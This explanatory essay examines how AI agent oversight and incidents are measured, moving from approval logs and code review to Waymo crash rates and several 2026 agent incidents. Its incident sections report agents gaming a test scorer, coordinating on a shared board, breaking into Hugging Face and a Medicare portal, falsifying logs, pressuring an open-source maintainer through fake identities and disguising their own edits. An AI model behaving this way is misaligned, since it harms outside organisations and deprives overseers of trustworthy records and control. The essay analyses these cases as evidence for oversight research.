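Suppose the furniture shop switches to a new agent in April. According to its logs, the supervisor averaged 30 seconds per request in March and 12 seconds in June, while the number of wrong orders stayed the same. She may have become careless while the agent improved, or she may have learned to spot the important details faster. Customers may also have sent simpler requests in June. A researcher could compare the shop with a second one that kept its old agent. If the supervisor there sped up just as much, the new agent probably isn't the reason. But this comparison works only if the two shops would have changed in the same way without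 the new agent, and the researcher can't confirm that from the logs.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of company records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. They come from thousands of customers who build agents on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into whole tasks. The second is a set of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these from start to finish, but nearly all involve programming.

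For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the customers' records, so they had Claude classify each tool call based on the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

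Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. If p is the true share of calls with a person involved, and Claude wrongly reports one in a share f of the other calls, the reported share is

p + f(1 − p).

If f were 20%, for example, a reported 73% would mean a true share of about 66%. The sample also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. An agent that makes 500 edits to a program counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment.

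People were involved less often in complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

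That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Users who approve each action can correct the agent at that point, so they have less need to interrupt it. Without approvals, a turn may last longer and give users more chances to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per minute could have stayed the same or fallen. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February, someone had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether their habits changed. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but that is fewer than two sessions per person on average, too few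 to show much about how individuals change.

### Being present and checking

Approval records show that a user approved an action, but not whether they read it first. A user who approves 200 actions in an afternoon without reading them looks as involved as one who reads each of them, and both look more involved than a user who turns approvals off but carefully reads the finished program. Anthropic acknowledges that customers may review an agent's work later, which its records would not show.

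Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of checking. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Turns without an interruption are even harder to interpret, because the record looks the same whether the user was watching a reliable agent or was away.

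Evaluators can't tell from ordinary logs what share of errors a person catches, because unnoticed errors aren't recorded. To measure that share, they still need to plant errors deliberately.

However, logs can sometimes show that a request wasn't properly checked. If the shop's supervisor approves a request without opening the photograph, she can't have compared it with the order. If she keeps the photograph open for 40 seconds, she may have compared the two, or she may have been answering the phone. The shop could therefore calculate the minimum share of approvals that she didn't check properly, but not the share that she did.

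### Code review under a productivity target

Code review leaves a richer record, because reviewers often write comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

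The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This figure excludes developers active for fewer than three months, so it covers 564 of the 802.

AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If adopters' output rose by 50% while their colleagues' rose by 20%, for instance, the estimated effect would be

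1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25,

or 25%. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. But developers chose when to start, and some may have changed other working habits in the same month. The estimated average effect of adoption also ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

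| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total amount of human review increased, even though the share of pull requests with a written comment fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those periods, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one quadrupled from 61 to about 245.

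He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six points. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a lot of badly broken code should have led to more reverts and urgent repairs.

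Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that review still worked as well as before. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. Reverts miss security holes that nobody has found yet, code that will be hard to maintain, and any faults that developers repair with a new change instead. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

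On the other hand, reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Also, a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The company could learn more by having senior engineers examine a random sample of merged changes and count the faults reviewers missed.

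Records from open-source projects are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review. Both findings can be true. For example, if nine projects each review all ten of their pull requests and a tenth reviews none of its 1,000, about 92% of pull requests go unreviewed, although the median project reviews everything. The 61% may also include changes that someone read without leaving a comment.

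*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, which suggests they paid less attention. The decline affected code with and without signs of AI use, so AI authorship may not be the whole explanation. However, developers can use AI without leaving a trace, and this rate can fall simply because changes get longer.

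### A social network for agents

Moltbook provides records of agents interacting with each other outside a laboratory. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit, but it is meant for AI agents, which post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a home page that listed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so at least 1.3 million agents (46%) can't have written a post.

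Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, tracked 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than researchers have observed in human social and economic systems.

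These results depend on who wrote the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says more cautiously that the agents "may operate autonomously". An agent registers with an API key, a kind of password for programs, and its link to a human owner is optional. The key doesn't show whether the agent decided what to post, its owner told it what to write, or a person used the key to post directly. *Form Without Function* (2026) also cites a report by the security company Wiz that a Moltbook database had exposed millions of API keys. Anyone who had copied a key could presumably have posted as that agent.

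Uncertainty about authorship weakens the evidence for social behaviour among agents. If an owner sees that a post is popular and tells the agent to write more like it, the data will show the agent responding to rewards, although it was the owner who did. A language model may also imitate the human forum discussions in its training data without caring about approval. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting on Moltbook is meaningfully social or "largely an as-if performance".

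Better records could help settle whether a person or an agent initiated an action. Shapira and colleagues had the agents' session logs in *Agents of Chaos* and could see that people had started most of the actions. Moltbook's public data contain the posts but not the instructions behind them. Authorship matters less for some security questions, because a harmful instruction can affect the agents that read it whether a person or another agent wrote it.

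### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol prices in Germany are a better record of how automated systems affect one another, because the law requires stations to report every price change. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) is based on prices from every German station between 2016 and 2018. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The software used machine learning but was not a language-model agent of the kind companies deploy now.

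The researchers didn't know which stations had the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how large those price changes were, and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed in other ways, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a particular station would, since a head office's decision is unlikely to depend on one station's manager. This technique, called an instrumental variable, would still mislead if brands that promoted the software also changed something else that raised their margins.

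The estimates changed as the work developed. Hammond and colleagues cited estimates of 9% and 28%, which match an early draft by Assad. Clark and Ershov (2023) give the later results in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Those results are based on four signs of adoption instead of three, with only about 20% of stations counted as adopters.

| Version | Rise in margin after adoption | Rise where all local stations adopted |
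|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 9%, only with local competitors | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still report that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted the software. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, but in the 2021 draft they found no significant change at those stations. A test of the software at one station would therefore have missed the effect on competition.

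The timing fits the idea that the programs learned not to compete. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. Each station also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but not more likely to follow a price rise. This is stronger evidence of punishment than the laboratory pricing games produced, because it comes from real markets and appears at about the same time as the higher margins.

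Higher margins at competing German petrol stations do not prove that separate pricing programs learned to collude. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems, so two competitors may have used the same program. A feature of that program could have raised both their margins. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to show whether competitors use the same program. They know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand broke competition rules.

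### Why driverless cars have a crash rate

Driverless cars also deal constantly with people and other machines, but their records include miles driven, a measure of their exposure to risk. US companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, since 2021. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

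Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies

841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

expected crashes and about 185 actual ones, or roughly 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8 for people. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three, chance alone could produce a measured reduction of 95% if the true reduction were anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

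An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, also favoured Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for driverless cars.

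The first dispute in comparing Waymo with human drivers is over which crashes to count. Waymo reports many crashes that a human driver might never report to the police. *Data*, a Tucson.com article, says that 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Analysts have to decide which of these a person would have reported. Comparing only crashes with injuries reduces the problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites research that used insurance claims instead and also found substantial reductions relative to human drivers.

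The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The benchmark for Phoenix is 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, about half the benchmark for all five areas combined. Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.58 is 71% below the local benchmark but would be 85% below the combined one. An average driver is also an easier standard than a sober, rested professional, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

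A crash rate can also miss dangerous behaviour. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents don't affect its crash rate. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo's software fix, so NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

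AI agents have no comparable public rate. News reports and incident databases record failures but not how many tasks agents completed without one. Developers can count tool calls, but they often don't know how the work turned out. The counts of failures and tasks must also cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for driverless cars, but warns that the incidents came from several places while the miles came only from California.

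Errors per tool call can also be misleading. Calls differ in importance, since one may read a file and another may pay a supplier. The rate also depends on how the agent divides its work. An agent that makes the same number of mistakes but splits each order into 40 calls instead of 10 will have a quarter of the errors per call. The furniture shop would do better to count orders. If six of 1,500 replacements were the wrong table, the error rate would be 0.4%, which the shop could compare with its error rate before it had an agent.

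## Incident investigations

An incident investigation examines why a single failure happened, which an error rate can't show. If the furniture shop's agent sends the wrong table, investigators can compare the customer's messages, the agent's log, the supervisor's approvals and the supplier's records to find the step where the order went wrong. This can show how several parties' actions combined, sometimes in ways that nobody had thought to test.

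### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

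The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't allow a successful attack. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared service.

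On the evening of 8 July, one agent used this service to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents with little time left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results so that other agents could learn from the outcome. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

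OpenAI designed a test of separate agents, but it became a multi-agent test. The score from such a run doesn't measure what one agent can do alone, since an agent may have passed with others' help or failed because it gave up its own task for the group. Testers who run many copies of a model at once need to check whether the copies are in contact before treating their results as independent.

After reading the paper on ExploitGym, the agents believed that a scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check. Sharing information did not correct this central mistake, and much of the agents' work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how to fool the scorer.

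### Logs and interpretations

The logs are strong evidence of who sent which message and in roughly what order. METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Hugging Face had its own record, so the evidence that the intrusion happened doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs alone.

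Some of the agents had tampered with those logs. METR found falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. Investigators of such agents need at least one record that the agents can't change.

The agents' motives are harder to establish. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's reconstruction, reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted information about the scorer. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in answers or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

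GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, sorted the reasons. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not clearly describe a misleading message attached to harmful code as deceptive. In another, it overlooked a large amount of data. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

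People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If each had a million tokens, someone who read 300 tokens a minute would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years. Many were several times longer than a million tokens.

METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that tried. The AI model used in the search may have missed some agents that considered it. The finding that none tried is more reliable, because a successful warning would probably have left evidence outside the transcripts too.

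### Influence or selection

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. The group may have changed their behaviour. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue, partly because its "peers" were doing it. Others gave in to pressure from fellow agents to sacrifice their own results. OpenAI had trained agents to work under other agents, which may also have made them more likely to follow instructions from the board.

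The group may instead have attracted agents that were already inclined to misbehave. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. An agent that cited its peers may have been justifying something it would have done anyway. The quick rise in participation after one agent found a way in doesn't settle the matter either, because that discovery also made the attack more promising for any agent that wanted information about the scorer.

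The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset to request access and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea. This suggests that agents influenced one another, but it is a single exchange, and the first agent already had doubts.

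Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same tasks in a closed environment and randomly choosing which ones can see a message board. They should include agents that have solvable tasks and have shown no sign of cheating. If those agents joined an attack much more often with the board than without it, the group would have changed their conduct. METR could not test the main model this way because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

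There is better evidence that the group could do things its members could not do alone, as theory predicts. In some experiments, one agent submitted its task and shut down while others waited to see what the scorer did next. A lone agent could not have learned anything from such an experiment. METR also believes the group reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have, but it had no comparison runs to confirm this.

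### Ten runs out of 122

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). The table breaks these down by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
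|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5 was about 21%, compared with 3% for Sol. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Like OpenAI, AISI accidentally allowed separate runs to affect one another, so the nine Mythos 5 runs can't count as nine separate decisions to misbehave.

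The rate also applies only to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

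In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. The maintainer refused the code. When its proposal was publicly challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another person who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

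The maintainer's refusal is valuable evidence because the stakes were real and nobody had warned the maintainer to expect an AI agent. Studies of supervisors seldom meet either condition. But one refusal can't establish a detection rate, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The timing matters for judging the agent's intentions, but it does not change the risk to the maintainer.

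### From access to notice in the Medicare case

Another incident shows more of what people did after an agent misbehaved. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 23 November, after a senator's request, the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these messages to reconstruct the following sequence of events, in Australian time.

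| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
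| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Accounts that date the access to 18 June are consistent with this, because it was still 18 June in the United States. The government received notice by email 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The email then went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

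These delays had different causes. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told parliament that the company had wanted to know more of the facts before telling anyone. He now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. At Services Australia, the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency initially rated the incident as low impact. Testing the agent could have revealed that it would ignore a refusal, but not that the warning would wait in an inbox.

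Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia had not detected its intruders, so an incident database that depended on victims' reports would have missed this case.

The number of Australian incidents depends on how an incident is defined. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) refers to breaches of at least four government websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the contacts with three sites other than Medicare's appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and Services Australia checked its own logs against the company's account.

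### The 2010 flash crash

Investigators of the flash crash, a much older failure among automated systems, had stronger powers. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their reconstruction that September. They could require records from exchanges and trading firms, which let them follow contracts from one trader to the next without relying on one company's account.

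According to the regulators, a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

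A simplified calculation shows how this could feed on itself. If each contract the program sold led to m trades in the next minute, the program would respond by selling

0.09 × m

more contracts. Its sales would grow from minute to minute if m were above about 11, even without any other trading. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts by other methods. The program did what its instructions required, and a test in a calm market might have found nothing wrong. The fall in the futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

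Some questions remained open even with access to everyone's records. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and claimed that he had contributed to the crash. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, though economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered. But the trading records allowed other people to re-examine the day and challenge the official explanation.

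No investigator of the Hugging Face incident has had comparable access. METR could request records from OpenAI but could not search the company's systems, and it relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. The furniture shop would have the same difficulty if its supplier refused to share its agent's logs. The shop could avoid this with a contract that gives it access to the relevant logs after a failed order.

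### Companies that investigate themselves

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies and the earlier training runs in which agents had already used message boards. Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack. OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings itself, but METR could not check whether the disclosure was complete.

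OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions during editing, but it stands by its findings.

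Some of OpenAI's conclusions still need an independent test. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thought it likely that filters against cyber misuse would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate. An outside team could replay the recorded actions through those safeguards and measure how many they stop and how early.

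A company also can't investigate an incident it hasn't noticed. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI has since started reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

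These numbers don't provide a failure rate. OpenAI has referred to billions of runs, and 100 affected organisations in a billion runs would be one in ten million. But if only a million of those runs could realistically have affected outsiders, the figure would be one in 10,000. One organisation may also have been affected several times, and the review may find more cases.

Even in a well-documented incident, the share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in the ExploitGym runs, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. They were 58% of the agents that used the message board. Among agents already active there before the attack, which had found the group and had time to join, more than 90% took part. None of these percentages predicts how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack another company.

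Australia may soon require companies to disclose more. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies could receive some protection from penalties if they report promptly. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can read the recommendations but not the evidence behind them.

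Mandatory reports would make it harder for companies to choose which failures become public. They would not reveal why an incident happened, and METR has called for separate investigations of causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes investigations that would examine whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, and that could take weeks or months. To calculate an incident rate, regulators would also need companies to report how many runs could reach outside systems, much as Waymo reports the miles its cars drive.
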